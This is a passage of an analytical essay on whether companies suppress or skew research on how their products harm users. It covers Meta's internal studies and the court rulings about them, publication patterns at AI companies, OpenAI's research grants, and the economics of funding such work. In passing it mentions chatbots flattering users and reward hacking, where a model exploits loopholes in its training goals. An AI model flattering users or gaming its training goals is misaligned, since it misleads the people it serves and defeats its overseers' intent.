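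A rule requiring companies to register studies in advance would have loopholes. A company already holds its users' data, so it could analyze the data first and register only the studies it knows will turn out well. Chatbot companies also run A/B tests routinely, and a register of every change to a button would be useless. The rule would have to single out studies that measure something like loneliness or dependence, which would give companies a reason not to measure them. Public research would still be needed alongside a register, to address questions that no company has chosen to study.

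### Meta's research on its users

Examples of suppressed research are hard to find because successful suppression keeps the research out of public view. Outsiders know an unusual amount about Meta because of leaks and lawsuits.

In 2021, former Meta employee Frances Haugen leaked a large collection of internal documents, including research on Instagram's harmful effects on teenagers' mental health. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) traces the later case brought by American states to the newspaper reports that followed the leak, which said Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls, including through problems with body image. In an interview in October 2021, Meta's head of global affairs denied that the company commissions research and then hides it.

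Meta evidently did look for harm, which is to its credit. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that in another internal study, material related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The teenagers may have sought the material out, so this doesn't establish that Instagram caused their problems. But an outsider would struggle to find even the correlation without knowing what each teenager saw.

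Some Meta staff had worried since 2017 that children were lying about their ages to use virtual reality headsets meant for older people. In 2025, four current and former employees gave Congress documents to support their claim that Meta had hidden research on the headsets' risks to children. They said that the company had deleted and edited evidence of harm, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children using the headsets, to avoid trouble with regulators. Meta replied that any such deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

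Meta's reply has some basis, because companies do face legal limits on the data they may keep about children. It is a better answer to the charge of deletion than to the charge that lawyers steered researchers away from the subject, because researchers could, for example, have asked parents for permission.

### The study of people who quit Facebook

The best-known dispute concerns Project Mercury, a 2020 experiment in which Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to find out what happens when people stop using Facebook. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who stopped for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less. American school districts that are suing Meta say the company then called off further work and told staff that the "existing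 media narrative" had tainted the results. They quote an employee who disagreed: "The Nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison."

Fast Company reported that the school districts also allege that Meta never disclosed the study and lied to Congress about what it knew. The districts' lawyers chose which internal messages to quote, so the filing is not a neutral account of the project.

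Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that Mercury was a pilot. According to Legal Reader, he said the researchers had designed the study to overcome "expectation effects" and stopped when the pilot failed to do so. People know when they have given up Facebook, so those who have read that it is bad for them may report feeling better because they expect to.

This objection is serious, and no experiment of this kind avoids it completely. Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by having their comparison group give up AI too, but only for a day. Expectations would make the harm look larger than it was, and the short duration would make it look smaller, so it is hard to say whether Mercury overestimated or underestimated it.

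The objection explains why Meta might have wanted a better study, but not why it kept this one private. The company could have published the results with a warning about expectations, and other researchers could have tried to design a trial that dealt with them. One study can't show whether Meta would have been as strict if people had felt worse without Facebook, which matters more here. A register of Meta's pilots, including the ones it abandoned, would help answer that.

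### The lawyers and the researchers

The most direct evidence that lawyers tried to influence Meta's research comes from a suit by the District of Columbia, which accuses Meta of breaking consumer protection law. Meta had handed over four documents, then took them back, saying they contained confidential legal advice. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia read them and ruled that the District could have them. The *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, dated October 23, 2025, describes their contents.

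In two of the documents, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of their research that showed Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable because of their stage of development. The lawyers were concerned that government investigators could use those parts. In the third, researchers discussed the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk from lawsuits. The fourth concerned a planned presentation to executives about harmful content that teenagers saw. All four date from between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta was already facing lawsuits over harm to young users.

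American law normally protects what clients and their lawyers say to each other in confidence, except when the client uses the advice to further a crime, a fraud or certain similar misconduct. Judge Williams found probable cause, a low standard of proof, to apply this exception, and stated in a footnote that the court had not decided whether Meta acted on the advice. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

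Two California judges considered the same documents in January 2026 and refused to apply the exception. The *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, quotes both judges. The federal judge had employees' sworn statements, which Williams had declined to consider. That judge found no sign that Meta had destroyed the underlying documents, since versions from before and after the advice still existed. The state judge held that a lawyer's advice on what direction future research should take, how to describe it and whether to publish it stays confidential, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

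The courts have continued to disagree. In June 2026 a federal magistrate judge ordered Meta to produce more versions of a disputed slide deck but again rejected the claim of crime or fraud, as Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reported. In July the District's appeals court refused to overturn Williams's ruling. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), it held only that she had made no "clear and indisputable error", not that her ruling was correct.

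The California rulings help Meta in court but make the wider problem look worse. In the state judge's view, a company may redirect a study on its lawyers' advice, soften the wording, and keep both the result and the advice private, and none of this is misconduct unless someone destroys or conceals the evidence. The federal judge also mentioned a version dating from after the advice, which suggests that somebody revised the work, although the changes may have been small.

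### Verdicts and a settlement

Juries have since ruled against Meta, but mostly on other questions. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that the company had knowingly harmed children's mental health and had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms, Newsday (2026) reported. The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, but the concealment it found was not of research on wellbeing. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

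A third trial, which began in Oakland, California, in August 2026, might have dealt more directly with Meta's research. The states accused Meta of misleading the public about harm to teenagers. The judge declined to bar all testimony in advance from Jason Sattizahn, one of the former Meta researchers who had spoken out about virtual reality. Daily Journal quotes her refusing to protect advice merely because "a lawyer with a business hat on told him to change things".

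The trial ended after eight days without a verdict, in a proposed settlement that needed a court's approval. Under the terms set out in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta would pay up to $17 billion over ten years, accept an independent auditor and stop making misleading statements about its safety features.

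According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Meta also said that the settlement would set up an independent foundation for social media research, and that the company would share data from consenting users with the foundation. This could help outsiders study teenagers' wellbeing, though the auditor will probably help them less. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Tech Policy Press that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

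This is good evidence that Meta found signs of harm, kept some of them private, and had lawyers who tried to limit what its researchers wrote. It is weak evidence of how common such conduct is, because nobody has a list of all Meta's studies and the cases that reach court are the ones that looked worst.

### What AI companies publish

The broadest evidence on AI companies comes from counting papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) from January 2020 to March 2025. They were written by researchers at five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or at six leading American universities. The study classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability papers. It found that companies concentrated on testing and adjusting models before release, and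 paid less attention to what happened once people were using them.

The researchers also searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words connected with high-stakes subjects, such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with half its authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for OpenAI. On that basis, 4% of company papers (67 of 1,527) dealt with these subjects, compared with 6% of university papers (217 of 3,578).

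The totals hide large differences between subjects. Dividing the counts by the number of papers from each group gives these rates:

| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Factual and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Flattery, persuasion, addictive features and reward hacking | 4 | 4 |

Companies published twice as often as universities on errors. Customers complain about errors, so companies have a commercial reason to study them. Universities published far more often on medicine and misinformation. The two groups published about equally little on the subjects in the last row, which are the closest to unintended effects on users. (Reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in its training goals, is mostly not about users.) That row includes only six company papers and 16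 university papers, none of which covered addiction or forming relationships with chatbots.

The search probably missed some relevant work. A paper about loneliness or emotional dependence would not count unless its title or abstract contained one of the search terms, such as "addictive" or "sycophancy". The OpenAI and MIT studies came out in the last month of the period, and several others have appeared since. The researchers could count only what companies had published, so they could not distinguish a company that had studied dependence and released nothing from one that had not studied it.

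Even so, commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation, because the university figure shows that academics mostly didn't rush to study what the companies avoided. Strauss and colleagues attribute much of this to a lack of data. Cost probably matters too, because following a thousand users for a year takes a large grant. Professors who don't work for OpenAI are free to ask whether ChatGPT makes people dependent, but independence alone doesn't give them the data or money to find out.

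*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) used a wider sample, about 6 million papers from 2010 to 2022, and also found that companies publish rather little on the ethical, social or legal side of AI. Only 34.5% of the companies that published AI research had published anything on these subjects, and they covered a narrower range of topics than academics did. Some leading companies, however, published as much of this work as elite universities. These exceptions may be a better guide to OpenAI or Anthropic than the average is, because most companies in the sample will never run a popular chatbot and nearly all the papers came out before ChatGPT.

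Evidence that AI companies have suppressed research internally is weaker than the evidence about Meta. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite Timnit Gebru, who led research on AI ethics at Google and lost her job there in 2020 after refusing to retract a paper on problems with large language models. Google maintained that she had resigned. The paper was published anyway, and it reviewed existing research rather than reporting on Google's users, so the dispute didn't hide any data from the public. It may, however, have made other employees more careful about what they write.

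Companies also keep research private for reasons unrelated to harm. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, and noted a report that it might be withholding research from competitors. A rule that managers must approve every paper may be meant to protect a new training method, but the same managers can also use it to stop a paper about lonely users.

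### How much bad news counts as candor?

Defenders of in-house research can point to a good deal of unflattering material that AI companies have released voluntarily, including OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update and Anthropic's figures on how often Claude flatters people. These disclosures show that commercial incentives do not lead companies to bury everything unfavorable.

A company can publish some unfavorable results and still be publishing selectively. In the invented example, the company released only the six studies that put the harm at 0.05 or less, and about half of those would have found slight harm. A reader who saw three mildly unfavorable results out of six might think the company was being frank, without knowing that it had withheld the 14 worst results. To judge a company's candor, outsiders need to know what share of its studies it publishes.

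OpenAI published its estimates of users in distress together with the news that its latest model responded to them better. This is reasonable, since people want to know about both the problem and the remedy. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that social media companies have often published the measures that worked, which gave an impression of steady progress whether or not their products were getting safer overall. A company would give stronger evidence of openness by reporting that a remedy had failed or that a profitable feature did lasting harm.

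Meta's incentives also differ from those of AI companies such as OpenAI. Facebook earns its money from advertising, so an extra hour of use is worth more to it than to a company that charges a flat monthly fee. Some AI companies also recruit staff and customers partly on their reputation for safety, which gives them a reason to publish. These differences are reasons not to assume that AI companies suppress as much research as Meta did. But Meta makes chatbots too, and has allowed explicit romantic role-play with some of them. Meta was also already facing lawsuits over harm to teenagers when its lawyers gave the advice that Williams described. Character.AI has since faced suits alleging that its "addictive-by-design" characters encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, so its lawyers have a similar reason to worry about what its researchers write down.

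### The risk that companies stop looking

The most troubling objection to forcing companies to disclose their findings is that they may do less research so that they have less to disclose. The states' case against Meta relied heavily on the company's own research and messages, according to EPIC, an American privacy group. A lawyer at an AI company might reasonably conclude that Meta would have been safer if its scientists had never studied whether Instagram harmed teenagers.

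The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes a related argument in its brief supporting Meta, that companies will be less frank with their lawyers if judges can expose the advice. The same fear could also affect company scientists, leading them to write a slide differently, or not write it at all, if they know a jury may see it.

This objection is stronger against lawsuits than against disclosure itself. Meta had no general duty to publish its research, yet the four employees say its lawyers were already steering researchers away from data about children. The current system, which lets companies keep findings private until a court demands them, also discourages them from investigating, though less visibly than a disclosure law would.

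Strauss and colleagues suggest offering companies some legal protection in return for sharing data. They compare this with American banking, where banks must report suspicious transactions to the government, face penalties if they don't, and aren't liable for reports made in good faith.

The comparison is limited because the law protects the bank from being sued over its report, for example by an angry customer, while a chatbot company is more afraid of being sued over the harm, with its own report as evidence. Protecting it from such lawsuits would encourage research but make it harder for injured users to win compensation. Lawmakers could compromise by barring plaintiffs from using the disclosed study but letting them prove the harm in other ways, such as with publicly funded research.

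Protection alone wouldn't make anyone ask an unwelcome question. Drug regulators deal with this by ordering manufacturers to carry out particular studies after a medicine goes on sale, so a company can't avoid unwelcome findings by not looking for them. A regulator could likewise require any chatbot company with, say, ten million users to measure dependence every year using a method chosen by outsiders. The company would still collect the data, but it would no longer decide whether to study dependence, how long to follow people or what counts as harm.

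## When companies pay outside researchers

A chatbot company could also give up some control by paying university researchers to study its users and letting them decide how. OpenAI has launched two such grant programmes, one on mental health and one on teenagers. If researchers funded by OpenAI were as free as those funded by the public, governments would have less reason to pay for the same research.

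### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced the mental health programme in December 2025 and offered up to $2 million in total. *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) lists the work OpenAI wanted, which covered both the risks and the benefits of AI. Projects were to produce datasets, tests for models, or insights that could inform OpenAI's own safety work. One example was a study of the slang for mental health problems that classifiers may miss. More than 1,000 people and teams applied. A panel of OpenAI's researchers and experts chose the winners, and the company had notified them by late January 2026.

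The teen programme, which opened in September 2026, is more generous. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offers $5 million for research on people aged 13 to 17, up to $1 million per project. Applicants can propose any method, from interviews to experiments, and must disclose industry funding and other conflicts of interest. OpenAI says it will favour projects that can produce trustworthy findings, whether or not they suit AI companies.

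Other terms give OpenAI more influence. The company will consider how well a project complements its internal research agenda. This may be meant only to prevent duplication, but a proposal to repeat one of OpenAI's studies, which is how outsiders check a company's findings, might score badly. OpenAI may also prefer research that involves ChatGPT, which puts a team that wants to study companion apps at a disadvantage, though it hardly shields OpenAI from scrutiny. A panel of "internal experts and advisors" picks the winners.

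Winners must send OpenAI an update in the first quarter of 2027, with early findings where appropriate, and a final report when they finish. OpenAI strongly encourages them to publish but doesn't require it. The company might learn that a feature harms teenagers months before anyone else, and could use the time to fix the feature or prepare a rebuttal. If the researchers decided not to publish, perhaps because they hoped for another grant, the public might never hear about the harm.

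Optional publication could also hurt OpenAI. Academics often don't write up studies that find no effect, because journals prefer striking results. If only the teams that found harm published, ChatGPT would look worse than it is. Requiring publication would therefore protect the company as well as the public.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed a charter on AI and children at the Paris Peace Forum and committed $2 million to a research network. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, the network's research teams control their own conclusions, and their findings will be published even if negative or inconclusive.

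OpenAI was due to notify the winners of the teen grants by November 13, 2026. It had not promised to name them publicly, and in early December no list was readily available. Its January update on the mental health grants didn't include winners' names either. However, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists all 14 winners of a different programme, and its *Advancing youth safety and wellbeing in EMEA* lists all 12 winners of another. Without the names, outsiders can't tell which projects never led to a paper.

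### The grantwashing argument

In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms* (2025), J. Nathan Matias and Avriel Epps, academics who study technology and its effects on people, criticised the mental health programme within weeks of its launch. They argue that the grants are too small to pay for good research on mental health, and that OpenAI is withholding the records that would help most. They predict that the studies will therefore be inconclusive, which helps companies avoid liability, and that the researchers will lose the public's trust for having taken the money. They see a precedent in Meta, which in 2019 announced grants of $50,000 to six scientists studying Instagram, safety and wellbeing.

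The mental health grants ranged from $5,000 to $100,000. Matias and Epps compare this with the median research grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health, which they put at $642,918 in 2024. That figure is plausible, since the average research project grant across all the National Institutes of Health (NIH), of which the institute is one, was $620,265 in 2024, according to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026).

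The comparison probably understates the gap. According to an older note from NIH, its totals cover a single fiscal year, not the life of a project. If the median is also a yearly figure, a typical four-year public grant would be worth about $2.6 million. OpenAI's largest mental health grant would then be about one twenty-sixth of that, rather than the one sixth that Matias and Epps calculated.

On the same assumption, the largest teen grant is worth between one and two years of a typical public grant. It would fund a little more research than that suggests, because NIH's totals include overheads (university charges for things like buildings and administration), while OpenAI lets winners spend no more than 10% on these. The whole $5 million would pay for almost eight years of research at the median public rate, which is roughly eight one-year projects or two four-year projects.

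In the trial that OpenAI ran with MIT, the 981 people who finished cost about $98,000, at $100 each, before anyone's salary. A $100,000 grant spent the same way would cover 500 people who use a chatbot and 500 who don't. If the chatbot increased loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, a simple comparison of the two groups would have only about a 35% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% threshold. To raise the chance to 80%, the team would need about 3,100 people and $314,000. It would need fewer people if it adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but it would still have to pay its staff.

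Matias and Epps are right that small grants will often produce inconclusive trials, but they go too far in saying that all such research will inevitably be inconclusive. A team could interview fifty people about their chatbot use, or collect slang, for much less than $100,000, and OpenAI had asked for a good deal of such work. One of the largest teen grants would also cover the bigger trial.

More money does little to fix the missing data. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07% for possible psychosis or mania, a university team would have to screen about 143,000 randomly chosen users to find 100 such people, while OpenAI could invite users it had already flagged. The team could recruit hospital patients, but it would miss everyone who never became ill enough to need a hospital. Under its terms, the teen programme offers no usage records and requires applicants to show that they can find participants themselves.

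Bigger grants may make the problem of trust worse. Matias and Epps found in their own research that grieving families who blame a technology company for a death refuse to talk to scientists who take its money. They expect courts and policymakers to doubt such scientists too. A professor whose laboratory depends on $1 million from OpenAI has more to lose by upsetting the company than one who got $5,000. OpenAI therefore can't answer both complaints just by spending more.

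The article is an opinion piece, and its claim that grantwashing "works every time" goes well beyond its evidence. The trial by Zhao and colleagues, which OpenAI partly funded, is a weak counterexample because it also received public money.

### Paying for the convenient method

A company could influence what a field concludes even if it paid researchers generously, shared its data, and never asked anyone to change a word. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats.

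In the late 1970s, Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown suggested that suppressing irregular heartbeats with drugs might prevent fatal heart attacks. He also warned that the drugs could make some patients worse. Researchers around him tested the drugs by counting deaths, while others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, checked whether the heartbeat became more regular. Checking the heartbeat took days or weeks instead of years, and it tended to make the drugs look good.

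Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quicker method. Winkle was one of them, but when he noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Those who kept their funding published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on panels that advised the drug regulator. In 1989 a randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased a patient's odds of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

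Morganroth had favored the quicker method before the companies paid him, so he could honestly deny that they had bought his opinion. They had only helped him do more of what he was already doing. A chatbot company could likewise fund psychologists who measure users' mood at the end of a conversation, and not those who check whether users still have friends two years later.

Suppose a chatbot harms people and ten researchers study it. Five use a method that detects the harm 20% of the time, and five use a method that detects it 80% of the time. Each publishes ten studies, so 50 of the 100 studies find harm. The chatbot's developer then gives three of the researchers who use the weaker method enough money to triple their output. Now 62 of the 160 studies find harm, or about 39%, even though no researcher has changed their mind, altered a result or hidden a study.

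A public agency could make this worse. The table shows what happens if it pays for 60 more studies.

| Who receives the extra money | Studies | Studies that find harm | Share that find harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Three researchers with the weaker method, from the company | 160 | 62 | 39% |
| The same three again, from a public agency that rewards productivity | 220 | 74 | 34% |
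| All ten equally, from a public agency that ignores company-funded work | 220 | 92 | 42% |

Holman and Bruner reached a similar conclusion with a computer simulation of 20 researchers comparing two treatments, one slightly better than the other. The simulated researchers shared their data and updated their beliefs rationally, but their methods differed in how good they made each treatment look. A company funded those whose methods flattered the worse treatment. From time to time a researcher left, and a newcomer copied the method of someone else in the group, most often someone productive. (In the invented example, a newcomer's chance of learning the weaker method would rise from 50% to 69% after the company's grants.)

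In the simulation, company funding made researchers less likely to settle on the better treatment. Adding a public agency that funded the most productive researchers made them more biased, but they did much better when the agency ignored company-funded work in measuring productivity. Public money meant to counterbalance OpenAI's could likewise increase bias, because agencies commonly judge applicants by their publications. Many of the company-funded heart researchers also had NIH grants.

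Industrial selection only works while researchers use different methods, and it is hard to recognize at the time because a method that rarely finds harm might be the right one. The heart researchers genuinely disagreed, and only a long trial could settle the question. Only OpenAI can check whether its grants have this effect, because nobody else has the proposals it turned down. Under the terms of its teen grants, OpenAI may prefer projects that can inform policy in the "near- or medium-term", and it wants early findings within months. Both could favor quick methods, even if nobody on the panel wants to protect ChatGPT.

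### What happened in medicine

Medicine has the best evidence on whether company funding is associated with favorable results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research, covers 75 papers. Each compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of 100 other studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 company studies would. The conclusions of company studies also matched their results less often, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98), which suggests that researchers introduced some of the bias when they wrote up their findings.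 Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

The company-funded studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks, and more often reported keeping people from knowing who had received which treatment. A careful reader using those checks would not have found the bias, which may come from earlier decisions, such as which rival treatment to test a drug against.

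The figure for results on harm is the most relevant to research on unintended effects, but it is also the weakest. The ratio was 1.37, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93. Only four papers contributed to it, and Cochrane rated their evidence as very low in quality. The true figure could reflect a large bias in the companies' favor, no bias, or a bias against them.

Hilda Bastian, who advises on conflicts of interest, complains in *There's Still Too Much Uncertainty About Conflict of Interest Bias* (PLOS Blogs) that the Cochrane review doesn't define sponsorship precisely or grade it by amount or type. A later review, from 2022, found no adequate studies of whether larger sums cause more bias. The medical evidence therefore can't settle whether research is any less biased when a professor gets a $5,000 company grant than when a company pays for and runs the trial itself.

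The bias may be smaller in chatbot research, because OpenAI's grant winners propose their own studies, while drug companies carry out some of the sponsored trials themselves. But regulators examine drug trials closely, and studies of lonely ChatGPT users usually get less scrutiny. It is reasonable to expect some bias from OpenAI's grants, but not to assume that it is 27%.

Bastian doesn't think a company compromises a publicly funded trial by supplying the drug, and the one small study of the question found no effect. This is slight support for an arrangement in which OpenAI supplies data and a public agency pays for the research.

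### Ties among social media researchers

The best recent measurement for technology shows how many researchers have ties to companies, not how those ties affect their results. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or written papers with their staff. They counted only ties within the journals' disclosure periods of three to five years.

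They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but the paper itself disclosed a tie in only 20% of cases. Authors explicitly declared no competing interests in 227 of the papers, yet 42% of these had ties.

A small group of scientists accounted for most of the ties. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more of the papers almost always had ties. About a third of the academics who edited the papers for the journals also had ties, and none of the published papers disclosed this. Assuming that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 whose names were public, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated that only about one paper in five had no ties among its authors, editors or reviewers.

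Industrial selection would produce this concentration, but so would companies simply wanting to work with famous scientists, and the study can't distinguish between the two. It also didn't test whether papers with ties were more favorable to the companies. It did find that ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. That fits the worry about companies shifting attention from products to users, though it doesn't prove that they caused the difference.

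The figure of 49% sounds worse than it is, because a paper about Facebook counts if just one of its authors recently wrote something with a Microsoft employee. But public records also miss many ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared them with the CVs of journal editors, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Two of the researchers belong to a university center that has received money and computing credits from Microsoft, as they disclosed in the paper.

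The study did not cover OpenAI or Anthropic, which have been popular for only a few years and can't have funded many academics for long. But Google and Microsoft also make chatbots, and a psychologist who moves from studying Instagram to studying ChatGPT will keep any existing ties to tech companies.

### Whether to take the money

The best practical reason to accept a company's grant is that public grants are hard to get. In 2023, 21.3% of applications for NIH research project grants succeeded. The rate fell to 13.0% in 2025 because applications rose and NIH made fewer new awards. It made fewer partly because it paid for more of them several years in advance. A young researcher may be unable to run a study without OpenAI's money.

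OpenAI's mental health grants were probably no easier to win. To fund 13% of its applicants, the company would have had to make at least 130 awards, averaging about $15,000 each. But OpenAI planned to notify the winners of its teen grants within 38 days of the deadline, whereas NIH usually takes many months. That speed is valuable when the chatbot a team wants to study may change before the money arrives.

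Researchers who refuse company money could also make their field more biased. In the invented example, suppose that the five researchers with the better method turn down company grants on principle. Even if the company picked three winners at random from the applicants, it would fund only people who use the weaker method. The share of studies that find harm would fall to 39%, the same as if the company had chosen the winners for their methods.

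Researchers who need the trust of bereaved families, or who expect to testify in lawsuits against AI companies, are probably right to refuse company money. Someone who develops a test for flattery risks less, because anybody can run the test on ChatGPT and see whether it works. Researchers who accept the money would be much safer with a written right to publish whatever they find. OpenAI's terms for the teen grants don't include that right, and winners must also accept a grant agreement that may add further requirements. A careful winner would ask for the right to publish before signing.

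## Who should pay for research on harm to users

Researchers who turn down company grants need another source of funding. Supporters of public funding say only governments will pay for enough of this work. Economists have a well-developed theory of why companies spend too little on research, but they worked it out for inventions, and it needs some changes to fit research on harm.

### Why companies pay for too little

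In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1962) gave three reasons why companies spend too little on research. Research is risky, and a company can't fully insure itself against failure. The company also can't keep all of the benefit, because other people learn from what it finds. Finally, a finding costs almost nothing to copy, so it does the most good when it is free to everyone, but then the company has nothing to sell.

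Arrow's example was a metal found, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. To collect the full value of its tests, the company that ran them would have to charge everyone who used the metal for its heat resistance, anyone who then thought of testing similar metals, and whoever benefited from those later tests. No patent office could keep track of this. Selling the finding directly is also hard, because buyers can't judge what it is worth until they have seen it, and then they have it without paying.

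Findings about chatbots are at least as hard to sell. If OpenAI showed that people become dependent on chatbots that claim to miss them, Google could immediately stop its own chatbot from making that claim. Users would get most of the benefit, and nobody could charge them for it.

Suppose five companies make chatbots, and a study that costs $10 million would prevent $100 million of harm. Each company would gain $8 million from the results, through fewer lawsuits and more satisfied customers. The other $60 million would go to users and their families. The study is worth doing, but a company that paid for it alone would lose $2 million.

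The five companies could split the cost, and each would come out $6 million ahead. But a company would do even better by refusing to join and letting the other four pay, which economists call free-riding. If all five try this, nobody does the study.

The argument so far supports cooperation between the companies as much as public funding, and five companies are few enough to reach an agreement. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but work together on safety information and standards. They think AI companies could do the same for some kinds of risk evaluation.

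Companies are less likely to cooperate on research into harm than on the inventions Arrow wrote about. An inventor wants the research to succeed, but a company that discovers its chatbot harms people may lose customers and give those customers' lawyers evidence. The last two rows of the table include an assumed loss of $9 million in business for each company if the research finds harm.

| What happens | Result for one company |
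|---|---|
| It pays for the study alone | 8 − 10 = −$2 million |
| All five split the cost | 8 − 2 = +$6 million |
| The other four split the cost | +$8 million |
| All five split the cost and lose business | 8 − 2 − 9 = −$3 million |
| Somebody else pays and all five lose business | 8 − 9 = −$1 million |

In the last row, the company would prefer that nobody did the study, even if it were free. The study is still worth doing, because its $100 million benefit leaves $45 million after subtracting the $10 million cost and all $45 million of lost business. A deal between the companies wouldn't get the study done, because they would all want to agree not to do it.

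Companies don't know what a study will find, so they will be most willing to pay for the studies they expect to be reassuring.

One weakness of the theory is that it assumes the companies are of similar size. If one of the five had 60% of the users and received 60% of the companies' $40 million gain, it would get $24 million and would be willing to pay for the study alone. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, describes the same possibility for powerful countries, which may find it worth paying for AI safety whether or not others contribute. OpenAI's studies with MIT are roughly what one would expect from a company with a very large share of the users. But a dominant company also has the most business to lose, so relying on it to pay works best for harms it can fix cheaply.

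A newcomer with a less habit-forming product would benefit from proving that ChatGPT makes people dependent. Arrow showed that a company that already controls a market has less reason to innovate than an outsider, because a new product partly replaces profits it was already making. If a chatbot earns $50 million and a safer design would earn $55 million, the company gains only $5 million by switching, while a newcomer that captured the market with that design would gain the full $55 million. Newcomers thus have good reason to look for harm, but they have less money and fewer users to study, and they would be unlikely to pay for research suggesting that all chatbots are bad for people.

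Richard Nelson, another American economist, made a similar case for public support of basic research in 1959. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) called this kind of explanation incomplete at best. Showing that companies do a job badly doesn't establish that universities do it well. In his 1959 paper, he had also given a positive reason, that universities and public laboratories are much more used to making their findings public. This matters more for research on harm than for most research, because a company will at least sell a better metal it discovers but may tell nobody about harm it finds.

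The theory also doesn't show how much governments should spend. Arrow wrote that, in principle, they should keep adding money until the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. In practice, he thought the best they could do was look at the returns on past research and adjust their spending. Research on chatbots and loneliness has barely started, and nobody has measured its returns, so governments don't have the kind of figure they would need, such as the $100 million in the example.

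### What companies and governments spend

Bak-Coleman and colleagues illustrate the shortage by noting that Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while the US government spent $267 million on grants to study misinformation and disinformation during all four years of the Biden administration. Meta's spending that year was more than 650 times the government's yearly average for those grants.

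The gap has since grown. Meta (2026) reported research and development costs of $57.4 billion for 2025, an increase of 31%. It later reported costs of $39.4 billion for the first half of 2026. At that rate, the company spends $267 million on research and development about every 30 hours.

The comparison is misleading on both sides. Meta's figure covers everything it counts as research and development, from virtual reality headsets to AI models. Its accounts don't separately list spending on research into how its products affect people, and that spending could be a tiny part of the total.

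Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite no source for the $267 million, but the same sum appears in *Taxpayer Funded Censorship* by OpenTheBooks, a group that tracks American government spending and regards these grants as a threat to free speech. OpenTheBooks added up grants since 2021 that had the word "misinformation" in the proposal, and many of them had little to do with technology. The largest it describes, worth $80 million, went to a foundation that supports the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for a network of charities giving out material on Covid and flu vaccines. Another, worth $234,401, was meant to improve the public's view of crabbing and commercial fishing.

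A search for "misinformation" would also miss most research on wellbeing. It would count a grant to study whether Instagram keeps teenagers awake only if the proposal mentioned misinformation. The $267 million therefore both overcounts and undercounts public research on social media.

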